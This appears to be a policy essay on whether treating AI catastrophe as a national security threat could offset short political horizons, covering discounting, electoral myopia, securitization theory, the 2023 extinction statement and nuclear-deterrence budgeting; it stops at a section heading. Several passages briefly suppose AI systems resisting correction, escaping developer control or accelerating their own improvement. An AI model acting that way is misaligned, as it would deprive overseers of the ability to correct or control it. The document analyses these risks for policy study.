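# Treating AI catastrophe as a national security threat: does it overcome short political horizons?

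## Why governments give AI catastrophe little weight, and what security framing is meant to change

AI catastrophe means mass death or the permanent loss of human control caused by advanced artificial intelligence, through misuse, accident, or the AI acting against its operators' intentions. No such catastrophe has happened, and researchers disagree widely about how likely one is and how soon it might come.

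One proposal is to treat AI catastrophe as a national security threat, like invasion or nuclear attack, for which governments pay for decades of preparation in the hope that it will never be needed. Describing a danger in these terms is called *security framing*. It becomes *securitization* if the people whose consent matters accept the danger as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The proposal assumes that ordinary politics gives such dangers too little weight. The usual explanation is that governments discount later harms, politicians look no further than the next election, and people handle small probabilities badly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI could lead to human extinction, gives versions of all three reasons.

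### Three reasons for neglect

Discounting means counting a cost or benefit for less the later it comes. An agency with a yearly discount rate r values a harm X that falls t years from now at X/(1 + r)^t today. The choice of r matters a great deal over long periods. A dollar of harm fifty years away counts for 37 cents at 2%, 23 cents at 3% and 3 cents at 7%. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 7% and 3% rates in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, with a uniform 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, which is critical of the current administration. The budget office rescinded that revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OIRA, the office's regulatory branch, applies 7% in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*,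 so an ongoing cost of $200 million starting in 2027 is counted as $163 million.

Discounting explains less of the neglect than these figures suggest. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost under $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of an event that kills at least five billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. Even with the 7% discount rate, the lowest official value for a statistical life and all the benefits arriving at the end of the decade, the American lives saved are worth $646 billion. The assumed reduction in risk is the weakest part of the estimate, since they argue only that it is plausible. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar result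 for AI alone. Even with no value placed on future generations, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, except where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a higher figure of at least 10% of consumption every year for a 1% risk, but that is for eliminating the risk completely, which no real programme offers. If these calculations are even roughly right, governments that followed their own accounting rules would already spend more than they do.

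The *electoral horizon* is the period over which a politician expects reward or blame, usually the time to the next election. The best-known evidence that it distorts disaster policy comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compares federal disaster spending in some 3,100 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but, on average, not for preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 in future damage. More than $7 of that saving arrives within a single election cycle, so delay cannot fully explain why voters don't reward it. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that preparedness earns less credit because voters can see a relief cheque but not the flood damage that a levee prevented.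 Nuclear war shows a related pattern, since each government may leave the danger to the next, as Rendall (2022) argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the view that voters are short-sighted. In two large national surveys, they found that most Americans want more spending on prevention, even if it means higher taxes or less relief, and say they would reward candidates for it more than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures did. They argue that voters hear little about prevention and that politicians underestimate the demand for it, citing earlier work in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. These findings are compatible with those of Healy and Malhotra, who measured how people voted rather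 than what they wanted. However, the surveys used a non-probability sample and asked about weather and disease, which people know from experience, so it is uncertain whether the same support extends to an unprecedented disaster. If it does, security framing would matter less for persuading voters than for making prevention visible and convincing politicians that voters care about it.

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) describes people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and lose sight of how likely it is. Sunstein argues that when emotions run high, people react to a 1% chance much as they would to a far larger one, and demand costly protection. The same neglect can also lead them to treat a risk as nonexistent even when its probability over a lifetime is far from trivial. Memory strongly influences which reaction people have. After an earthquake, the share of people with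 earthquake insurance rises sharply, then falls steadily as the memory fades. No one remembers an AI catastrophe, so indifference is the likelier response until something frightening happens.

### A four-year term and a fifty-year plan

A small sum shows how much depends on the horizon. It is an illustration and not an estimate of anything about AI.

Suppose a disaster that would cause a loss of L has a 1% chance of happening each year and can happen only once. The chance that it happens is about 3.9% over a four-year term (1 − 0.99^4) and about 39.5% over fifty years (1 − 0.99^50). Now suppose a measure would halve the yearly chance to 0.5%, at a cost of 5% of L paid at the start. Over T years, the measure is worth the drop in the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss, or (0.995^T − 0.99^T) × L. That is about 2% of L over four years and about 17% over fifty, so a politician who counts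 only four years would reject the measure, while a planner who counts fifty would accept it.

| Who weighs the measure | Discount rate | Worth of the measure | Worth minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician, four years | none | 2.0% of L | −3.0% of L |
| Planner, fifty years | none | 17.3% of L | +12.3% of L |
| Planner, fifty years | 3% | 9.8% of L | +4.8% of L |
| Planner, fifty years | 7% | 5.8% of L | +0.8% of L |

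Even at the highest official discount rate, the planner narrowly goes ahead. With these numbers, the short horizon weakens the case for going ahead more than discounting does, which is consistent with what Shulman and Thornley found with theirs.

### Where security framing enters the sum

Advocates of security framing hope it will persuade politicians to act on AI catastrophe when they otherwise would not, and it could do so by changing any of five parts of their calculation.

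Security framing could raise the perceived probability of catastrophe. All else equal, the politician with a four-year horizon supports the measure once he believes the yearly chance is about 2.7% rather than 1%. Briefings from intelligence agencies might persuade him of that. They would correct his estimate if he had been ignoring a real danger, but they would exaggerate the danger if 1% was right.

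Security framing could raise the perceived loss. The measure is worth its cost within one term if the politician feels the loss as a little over two and a half times L and the cost stays the same. Talk of national survival may well have this effect on people unmoved by a dollar figure. Sunstein warns that even public-spirited officials can exploit probability neglect to win attention for problems that may or may not deserve it.

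The politician's horizon itself could lengthen. The measure breaks even at about eleven years, so he would need to think like a planner for less than three terms, far short of fifty years. Security institutions with long procurement cycles might impose an eleven-year horizon on him.

A change in the decision rule would be more drastic. The calculation so far uses expected value, the loss multiplied by its probability. Under a worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, the chooser compares only the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. Sunstein allows that this may be sensible when people cannot assign probabilities at all, and some would say that they cannot for AI catastrophe. Followed strictly, however, maximin would reject the measure in the example, because halving the chance of catastrophe leaves the worst outcome unchanged and adds the cost of the measure.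 Maximin favours measures that rule the loss out or make it smaller. Officials who talk of planning for the worst probably mean something looser, preparing whatever the odds, and the risk is that nobody asks any longer whether a given measure is worth its cost. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein thinks that focusing people's attention on the worst case can cure neglect. Sunstein's *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) describes the opposite failure in response to a security threat, where public fear is out of proportion to the danger and the legal system responds to that fear.

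Finally, security framing could change who decides. If the choice passes from a minister who faces an election to officials who will still be in post after it, the fifty-year figure may govern although no politician has changed his mind about AI. (A rival state that is building the same technology complicates all of this, since one country acting alone may not halve the danger.)

### If the danger is near

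The argument that short political horizons lead governments to neglect AI catastrophe assumes that the risk is spread thinly over decades. If much of it falls within the current term, even a politician who looks only four years ahead has a strong selfish reason to care.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey on this point. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists in AI risk took part in up to three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. The panel gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organizations and governments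 carry on as they are. The chance was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, the chance for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, close to the halving in the illustration.

This study defines "catastrophic" as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things such as democratic norms, a threshold far below extinction. Covid-19, which by Jones's figures killed more than seven million people, would qualify. The 18 risks also include false information and unemployment, which can cause $100 billion in damage without anyone losing control of an AI system. The estimates depend heavily on the threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments, where a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths, gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also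 caution that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists without a forecasting record, that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, and that they did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 risks would cause a catastrophe.

Taken at face value, the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities implies a chance of about 4.7% a year. In the illustration, halving that chance is worth about 8% of L within a single term, so the measure's benefits cover its cost before the next election. A politician who believed the panel would have reason to support the measure without looking past that election. But L here is the loss from a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, and the panel gives no number for human extinction.

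Forecasts of AI progress divide along similar lines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert placed artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The same panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that most forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. Among forecasters who expect faster progress, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

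In November 2026, forecasts of fast AI progress became even faster. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks inside the developer Anthropic and reported that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects the reactions. Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Most people who fear such outcomes expect them in a few years, not a few months, the magazine notes, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report.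 In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but objects to treating it as the baseline.

The slower forecasts have been less accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, though a forecaster can be right about capabilities and wrong about whether they lead to disaster.

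On the fast view, most of what matters happens before the 2028 American presidential election, so the electoral horizon is not the obstacle. Politicians may still do nothing, because they do not believe the forecasts or because voters will give them no credit for a disaster that does not happen. On the slow view, six presidential elections come before the median date, and the horizon problem is as bad as the illustration suggests. Nobody in office can be sure which view is right, and politicians can easily prefer the slow one because it lets them put off acting this year. Security framing therefore has to convince people quickly if the danger is near, and keep them working on it for decades after the alarm has worn off if the danger is distant.

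### Weight, persistence and direction

Three tests follow for any attempt to present AI catastrophe as a security threat.

*Weight* is the amount of attention and money that governments give the danger. In the illustration, it rises whenever the politician's answer goes from "no" to "yes", whichever term in the sum caused the change.

*Persistence* is whether that weight outlasts a change of government. The 2% discount rate of 2023 did not persist, because a new administration withdrew it after fifteen months. Earthquake insurance does not persist either, because people drop it as memories fade.

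*Direction* is whether the attention and money go to reducing the danger itself. The illustration assumes that the money halves the yearly chance of disaster. But a government could pass the tests of weight and persistence with a large, lasting programme labelled "AI security", spend the money on building more powerful systems sooner, and leave the yearly chance unchanged or raise it.

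## How an issue becomes a security issue

The best-known theory of how an issue comes to count as a security matter comes from the Copenhagen School of international relations. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), building on essays such as Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). In their view, security is a way of treating an issue, and politicians can apply it to migration or pollution as well as to an invading army.

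### The steps in the Copenhagen account

The process begins when an actor presents the issue as a threat. The actor is usually a head of government or a senior official, though scientists and campaigners can try too. Wæver compares the act to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words does something. An official who calls an issue a matter of security claims a special right to use whatever means will stop the threat. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the main actor in the United States was President George W. Bush.

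The actor then names a referent object, the thing whose survival is at stake. Wæver's original concept centred on the state, which survives as long as it keeps its sovereignty. He added society, whose identity can be threatened, and later work added the economy and the environment. The choice of referent object can hide differences in who is at risk. Politicians often describe suicide attacks as a "global" threat, but the attacks worry some people much more than others, as E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* points out.

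The speaker then claims that the threat is existential, meaning that the referent object will not survive, or will not survive as itself. The danger need not be military. Wæver's test is whether it could overturn the political order and so change the terms on which people decide everything else. Bush claimed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might use them or pass them to terrorists.

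Buzan and colleagues describe a convincing case as a plot with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. The actor asks the audience to permit this way out, which in 2003 was the invasion of Iraq.

The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, such as voters or legislators. Buzan and colleagues consider an issue securitized only once the audience accepts it as a security issue. Bush convinced most Americans that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but the invading forces found no stockpiles. *'Securitization' revisited*, a survey of the research, cites his success as evidence that security issues need not reflect the facts.

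Acceptance of the claim opens the way to extraordinary measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that ordinary politics would not allow. For the Copenhagen School, an issue can become a security issue without the government taking such measures, as long as the claim has enough support for the government to be able to justify them.

A securitizing move succeeds only if the audience accepts it. Wæver's main example of failure is the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, governments there had responded to demands for change by declaring them a threat to the system, and loyal elites had rallied behind the governments. In 1989 those elites lost confidence, and nobody was willing to make that declaration. Wæver adds that speakers always risk some of their authority when they appeal to security. A minister who declares AI an existential threat and persuades nobody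 may therefore find it harder to try again.

*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) quotes three conditions that Buzan and colleagues think make an audience more likely to accept a security claim. The claim should follow the "grammar of security", the plot described above. The audience should see the speaker as having authority. The alleged threat should have features that make it easy to believe in, and tanks on a border have more of these than a computer program does. AI catastrophe fits the plot easily and eminent scientists warn of it, but it is harder to believe in because nobody has seen one happen.

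### Why a threat to survival comes first

Ordinary politics compares one use of money with another. The politician in the earlier illustration rejected a measure because it cost more than it was worth within his term. Wæver argues that a threat to the state's survival must be dealt with before all others, because every other question becomes irrelevant if the state ceases to exist. A politician who accepts this no longer weighs the measure against hospitals and roads, so he can support it without raising his estimate of the probability of catastrophe or lowering his discount rate.

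The point of no return also makes a distant danger urgent. Suppose an AI catastrophe would occur in fifteen years, but the decision that makes it unavoidable, such as handing essential infrastructure to systems nobody can later switch off, will come in three. The deadline for action then falls within a single term of office. The speaker has to show only that the last chance to prevent the disaster is near, which may be easier than showing that the disaster itself is near.

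Securitization theory's most direct answer to short political horizons is that a security threat comes first, but this has limits. The rule helps a government decide which problem to take up but not which measures to adopt, so urgency can help a costly and useless measure as much as a good one. If officials accept that nuclear war, pandemics and AI each threaten survival, they still have to rank them, which brings probabilities and costs back into the decision. Urgency also does much more to give an issue weight than to keep attention on it, because deadlines can pass without anything visible happening. Until the disaster arrives, a true warning about a point of no return looks exactly like a false alarm, and a government that has heard several such warnings may stop listening.

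### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement. It calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people regard it as the clearest attempt to present AI catastrophe as a threat to survival, but it completes only some of the Copenhagen steps.

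The speakers were more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta signed. Its list of notable signatories includes a former president of Estonia but no serving head of government. The signatories therefore had authority as experts but not as officeholders, and nobody on that list could claim a special right to act. The executives' warning is more credible because it goes against their commercial interest, but it also raises the question of why they kept building the systems.

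The referent object is humanity, since the danger is extinction. Securitization on behalf of something larger than a state is called macrosecuritization, and a later section covers its particular difficulties. The signatories explicitly claimed an existential threat, but they gave no probability, date or point of no return.

The statement is meant for a broad audience. Its preamble says it should help people voice concerns about the most severe risks and "open up discussion" (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, gives another aim, which is to move the risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas considered acceptable in public debate.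 These aims are reasonable, but they differ from asking a legislature for money or powers, and nobody who could grant either had a proposal to accept or refuse.

The statement proposes no measures. In the press release, Hendrycks goes a little further, calling for global action, "guardrails", new institutions and as much effort as the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. None of this requires secrecy or emergency powers. The statement also departs from the Copenhagen model by placing AI *alongside* other dangers, whereas a threat to survival in Wæver's sense has to be dealt with first.

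Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, classify the statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization because it names extinction, calls for urgent action and compares AI with nuclear war, which has historically justified exceptional measures. The first and last reasons are fair, but the statement contains no deadline, adversary or exceptional measure, and "mitigating" a "risk" is the vocabulary of risk management. It is better described as the opening of a securitizing move, because it claims an existential threat but offers no way out.

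The press release also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. If the poll is accurate, much of the public already believed in the danger before the statement appeared, and that belief alone had not led to extraordinary measures. To test whether an audience accepts a threat in the Copenhagen sense, pollsters would have to ask what people would let a government do about it.

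### Who has to agree

Thierry Balzacq's main revision concerns the audience and the context. In *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), he argues that a speaker's words succeed only when they connect with what the audience already feels and needs, in circumstances that make the claim believable. His later definition, quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, adds metaphors, images, emotions and policy tools to the means an actor uses to convince an audience that something it values is critically vulnerable. On this account, the same speech about AI could fail in a quiet year but succeed soon after a serious accident.

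Stritzel traces the problem to the Copenhagen texts, which sometimes treat the utterance itself as the act that makes something a security issue and sometimes describe a negotiation between speaker and audience, in one case both on the same page. He sides with the second reading and ties a speaker's influence to the wider setting. If he is right, a president's speech is not enough, and advocates of security framing also need officials who trust them, a public that can imagine the danger and a proposal ready when the issue gets attention.

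There may also be more than one audience to convince. *'Securitization' revisited* describes work by Mark Salter, who distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a convincing case. It also discusses Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq. Tony Blair failed to win moral support from the public, but formal support from Parliament was enough to go to war. A government that wants to act on AI catastrophe may likewise need only a vote in the legislature. But the next legislature can reverse that vote, and has little reason not to if the public doesn't support it. Formal support may therefore be enough to give the issue weight, but persistence probably requires moral support as well.

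### Security as bureaucratic routine

The Paris School, a group of scholars around Didier Bigo, focuses more on the daily work of security professionals than on speeches. Police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts decide what counts as dangerous when they build databases, draw up risk profiles and share files. They need no dramatic declaration, and usually no audience votes on what they do. *‘Securitization’ revisited* places the Paris School outside securitization theory proper, though the school also studies what makes something a security problem.

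For advocates of the proposal, success is a moment of public acceptance if the Copenhagen School is right, but if Bigo is right, it could also be an office with forty staff, a budget line and a form that developers have to fill in every quarter. Such an arrangement attracts little attention but could outlast several governments, since abolishing it takes more effort than renewing it.

However, routine can also skew which risks get attention. Security professionals tend to define problems in terms of the tools they already have. An intelligence service that takes on AI catastrophe will probably be good at finding spies who steal model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, but less good at judging whether a system can escape its developer's control. It may then report on theft every year, while the risk of losing control gets little attention from anyone.

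### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Olaf Corry revises the theory by distinguishing a second kind of danger. In *Securitisation and 'Riskification'* (2012), a paper on climate change, he argues that politicians often treat an issue as a security matter without pointing to an enemy or declaring an emergency. Instead, they describe the conditions that make harm possible and propose lasting changes to make society less vulnerable. Corry calls this riskification, or second-order security. This approach, called risk-based security below, assumes that some dangers will never go away and that governments have to manage them permanently.

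Mark Rhinard and colleagues (2024) use the distinction in a study of how countries adapt to climate change. They compare threat-based security, risk-based security and ordinary politics. The first three rows of the table follow the version that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted for AI. The last row is an illustration.

| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
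| How speakers describe the issue | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that people can measure and adjust |
| What they call for | Defence against an external threat | Better governance and greater resilience | The best balance between this and other goods |
| What they can justify | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs |
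| An example for AI | Seizing a data centre to stop a dangerous system | Requiring proof of safe operation well beyond expected use | Weighing the cost of safety tests against economic growth |

Risk-based security differs from ordinary politics in how it treats safety margins. Engineers design bridges to carry several times the expected load because estimates can be wrong, not because they have calculated that each extra tonne of steel pays for itself. A government that applied this principle to AI would keep to normal political rules but pay for more protection than its best estimate of the risk required. That protection would be less exposed to each year's budget bargaining.

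Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure the difference in American texts about AI. They labelled passages in 25 documents from government, technical organisations and the press with terms such as "regulation" or "adversary", then counted the labels. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3% of the labels were "regulation" and 1.6% were "militarization". In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the shares were 3.3% and 10.7%. They conclude that an institution's mandate shapes how it talks about danger, and suggest more tentatively that the party in power does too. Part of the contrast follows from the type of document, because an executive order tells agencies what to do and so mentions regulation more often than a strategic report. The figures describe language and do not show which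 approach made anyone safer.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that many proposals for AI do not need security language. The 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, much as drug and aircraft makers do. But they think a system in which a government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. They prefer risk-based security for the long term, followed by a gradual return to ordinary politics, but warn that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem normal and encourage people to monitor themselves.

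For the three tests, whether AI catastrophe is treated as a threat or a risk matters more than whether it is called a security issue. Treating it as a threat produces weight quickly because it sets other priorities aside, but this depends on a sense of emergency that is hard to maintain for decades. Risk-based security is designed to last, but a safety margin against an invisible danger gives politicians little to announce, the same difficulty that Healy and Malhotra found with preparedness spending.

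### Whether to use the label at all

Wæver prefers "less security, more politics!" He coined the slogan for the Cold War, when Eastern European governments could answer almost any demand for change by calling it a threat to the state. In his account, Western negotiators did better by giving those governments fewer reasons to feel threatened, so that trade and travel could become ordinary questions again. Moving an issue out of the security domain in this way is called desecuritization. Wæver generally prefers it because the security label gives power to those who already rule, and they can use it for their own purposes. Other members of the Copenhagen School also feared that a wider concept of security would lead to excessive responses outside legal and political limits, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025).

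Wæver's case against treating the environment as a security issue is a useful comparison for AI. He notes that polluters do not intend the damage, whereas the language of security developed around enemies who intend harm. He cites Richard Moss's argument that security calls for centralised state action, which suits an armed attack but not most environmental problems. He also cites Daniel Deudney's argument that security encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them". Wæver adds that looking for threats abroad draws attention away from a country's own contribution. He quotes Buzan, who would rather make producers and consumers count environmental costs in their accounts than give the state emergency powers.

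These arguments apply unevenly to AI catastrophe. Misuse involves a hostile actor, such as a group planning a biological attack, while an accident does not. A system acting against its operators' intentions may pursue its own goals and resist correction, but it has no territory or government, and calling it an enemy explains little about how its developers should have trained it. Centralised control makes more sense for AI than for pollution, because far fewer organisations can build the most advanced models than can emit carbon dioxide. The worry about "us" and "them" seems the most serious. If a danger has no obvious enemy, people who think in terms of enemies will look for one, and a rival country building the same technology is the easiest to find.

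Unlike Wæver, Rita Floyd argues that securitization can be right. *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts just war theory, which sets conditions for when a state may fight and how. Under Floyd's conditions, a government may securitize an issue only if there is a real, not merely perceived, existential threat to something that deserves protection because it serves basic human needs. The government must sincerely intend to protect it and expect the good to outweigh the harm, and securitization must be more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives. Other conditions limit the measures the government may take and require it to end them when the threat has passed.

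Humanity clearly deserves protection, but people who disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe will also disagree about whether the existential threat is real, and Floyd's conditions do not settle that dispute. The requirement of sincere intention is more useful in practice. A government that invoked extinction to fund a faster weapons programme would fail it, and would also fail the test of direction. The comparison with alternatives is probably the hardest condition to meet. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may already want prevention, so a government should first try telling them what it is doing and asking for their support. If the danger is only a year or two away, however, there may not be time to find out whether ordinary politics would work.

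### When the danger is real

Copenhagen School scholars usually leave open whether a threat is real, because they want to explain how people come to treat it as one. They borrowed this approach from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued that an act such as a promise can succeed or fail but cannot be true or false. The approach works well for studying politics after the fact but is of little help to someone deciding what to do about AI.

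An issue is securitized when an audience accepts it as a security threat, but the audience's judgment is not evidence of whether the danger is real. Americans accepted the threat from Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. An audience may also reject a warning about AI because the speaker lacks standing or the threat is unfamiliar, and neither reason affects how AI systems behave.

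Wæver's preference for ordinary politics is also harder to defend without evidence that ordinary politics will deal with the problem. Desecuritizing a false threat removes a burden, but a real threat passes to other institutions, which may neglect it for the reasons given in the previous section. The harms Wæver describes are still real, but they have to be weighed against the harm from inaction, which for AI catastrophe could be very large. His argument is strongest against open-ended emergency powers and much weaker against a risk-based approach, which gives officials fewer such powers.

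### Describing cases and predicting them

Critics object that securitization theory explains events after they happen but cannot predict them. Wæver partly concedes this, writing that when a society's identity is threatened, nobody can predict who will speak up, and that how much legitimacy a speaker had becomes clear only in hindsight. *‘Securitization’ revisited* attributes much of the difficulty to Buzan and colleagues' failure to specify what counts as acceptance by the audience. Without such a standard, researchers cannot easily show that one explanation of a case is better than another.

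One proposed solution is to treat a change in policy as the sign that an audience has accepted a threat. This gives researchers something to observe, but their reasoning becomes circular if they then use acceptance to explain the change in policy. For example, if a government passed a strict AI law, a researcher could cite the law as evidence of successful securitization, although it might have passed because insurers lobbied for it. To avoid this, the researcher would need a separate measure of acceptance from before the vote, such as a survey of what legislators would permit and why.

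Defenders can reply that the theory was meant to show what people do when they call something a security issue, not to make predictions. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not justify using the theory as a guide to what will work. Its conditions for success still support some rough expectations. An AI disaster that killed many people would be a threat that people had seen, which the 2023 statement lacked, and a head of government could then win acceptance far more easily than 350 experts could. The theory does not indicate whether the resulting measures would be the right ones, or how long they would last.

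## How nuclear deterrence keeps a rare event on the budget

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet the United States plans to spend about $95 billion a year on its nuclear forces over the coming decade. Advocates of security framing want a similar budget for AI catastrophe, one that each new government renews even though the disaster may never happen.

Deterrence means convincing an adversary that an attack is not worth making. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, describes two ways to do this. A state can make the attack likely to fail, or it can threaten a punishment so severe that even a successful attack would leave the attacker worse off. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of punishment, because no defence can reliably stop a large missile attack. The adversary has to believe that the state has the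 means and the will to carry out its threat, and that the state will not harm it if it holds back.

Deterrence also requires weapons that can survive an attack. If a surprise attack could destroy all of a state's missiles on the ground, its threat to retaliate would not be credible. Planners therefore care less about how many weapons a country has than about how many would survive a first strike.

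### From an adversary's missiles to an eighty-year programme

Planning starts with what an adversary could do. Intelligence agencies count its missiles, estimate how accurate they are and judge how many more it could build. Its intentions matter less at this stage, because a new leader can change them in weeks, while a missile force takes decades to build.

Planners then set a requirement for how much damage the country must be able to inflict after absorbing the worst attack the adversary could launch. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put it at roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He intended this to be more than any Soviet leader would accept, and he could set it without knowing how likely a war was.

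Planners can calculate the size of the force from the number of warheads that must reach their targets. In an invented example, that number is 200. If half the force would survive a surprise attack, 80% of the surviving weapons would work and 90% of those would get past the adversary's defences, the country needs 200 / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 556 warheads. If the adversary improves its missiles so that only a quarter of the force would survive, the country needs about 1,111. The formula doesn't include the probability of war, so officials who disagree about how likely war is will get the same answer if they accept that 200 warheads must reach their targets.

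This is the loose kind of worst-case planning described earlier, in which officials prepare whatever the odds. It removes the obstacle that stopped the four-year politician, since nobody has to multiply a loss by a small probability, but it also leaves nobody responsible for estimating that probability. *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, an article from the US Air Force's university, compares the risk of a nuclear explosion that American leaders accept from terrorists with the risk they accept in a confrontation with another nuclear state. It argues that the gap is so wide that leaders can hardly hold both attitudes knowingly. If so, they have never decided how much risk the arsenal is supposed to leave.

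The last step is to buy the forces. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has to estimate their ten-year cost for Congress every two years. The latest estimate, in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), is $946 billion. Of this, $357 billion is for operating the forces, $309 billion for modernising missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads, and $151 billion for modernising laboratories, communications and warning systems. The other $129 billion is for overruns that CBO expects based on past experience. The total is more than twice what Shulman and Thornley estimated for a decade of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters combined.

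These purchases outlast the governments that make them. The Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III, its current land-based missile, in 1970. Defence officials now think that some of these missiles could still be in service in 2050, after eighty years and twenty presidential elections. Its replacement, the Sentinel, is late and over budget. In January 2024 its rising costs triggered a review required by law. The Department of Defense finished the review that July and estimated the total at $141 billion in 2020 dollars, 81% above the 2020 baseline of $78 billion, but concluded that the programme should continue. Few flood or pandemic preparedness programmes would be likely to survive an overrun on that scale.

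The ten-year estimate has also grown under presidents of both parties. The Arms Control Association's *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises* gives $494 billion for the 2019 edition and $634 billion for the 2021 edition, and CBO's 2023 figure was $756 billion. The growth overstates the change in policy, because the figures include inflation and each edition covers later years, when more programmes have reached the expensive production stage. The move to later years accounts for 41% of the latest rise in budgeted amounts.

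CBO notes that nuclear forces became less prominent in US defence policy after the Cold War, and that for several decades the United States fielded no new ones and instead extended the life of those it had. In 2014 they took 3.9% of defence funding. The share was due to rise to 7.4% in 2025 and 9.1% in 2031, largely because so many old systems need replacing at once. The United States therefore kept its commitment to nuclear forces after the Soviet Union disappeared, but spent less on it.

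### What carries the commitment past elections

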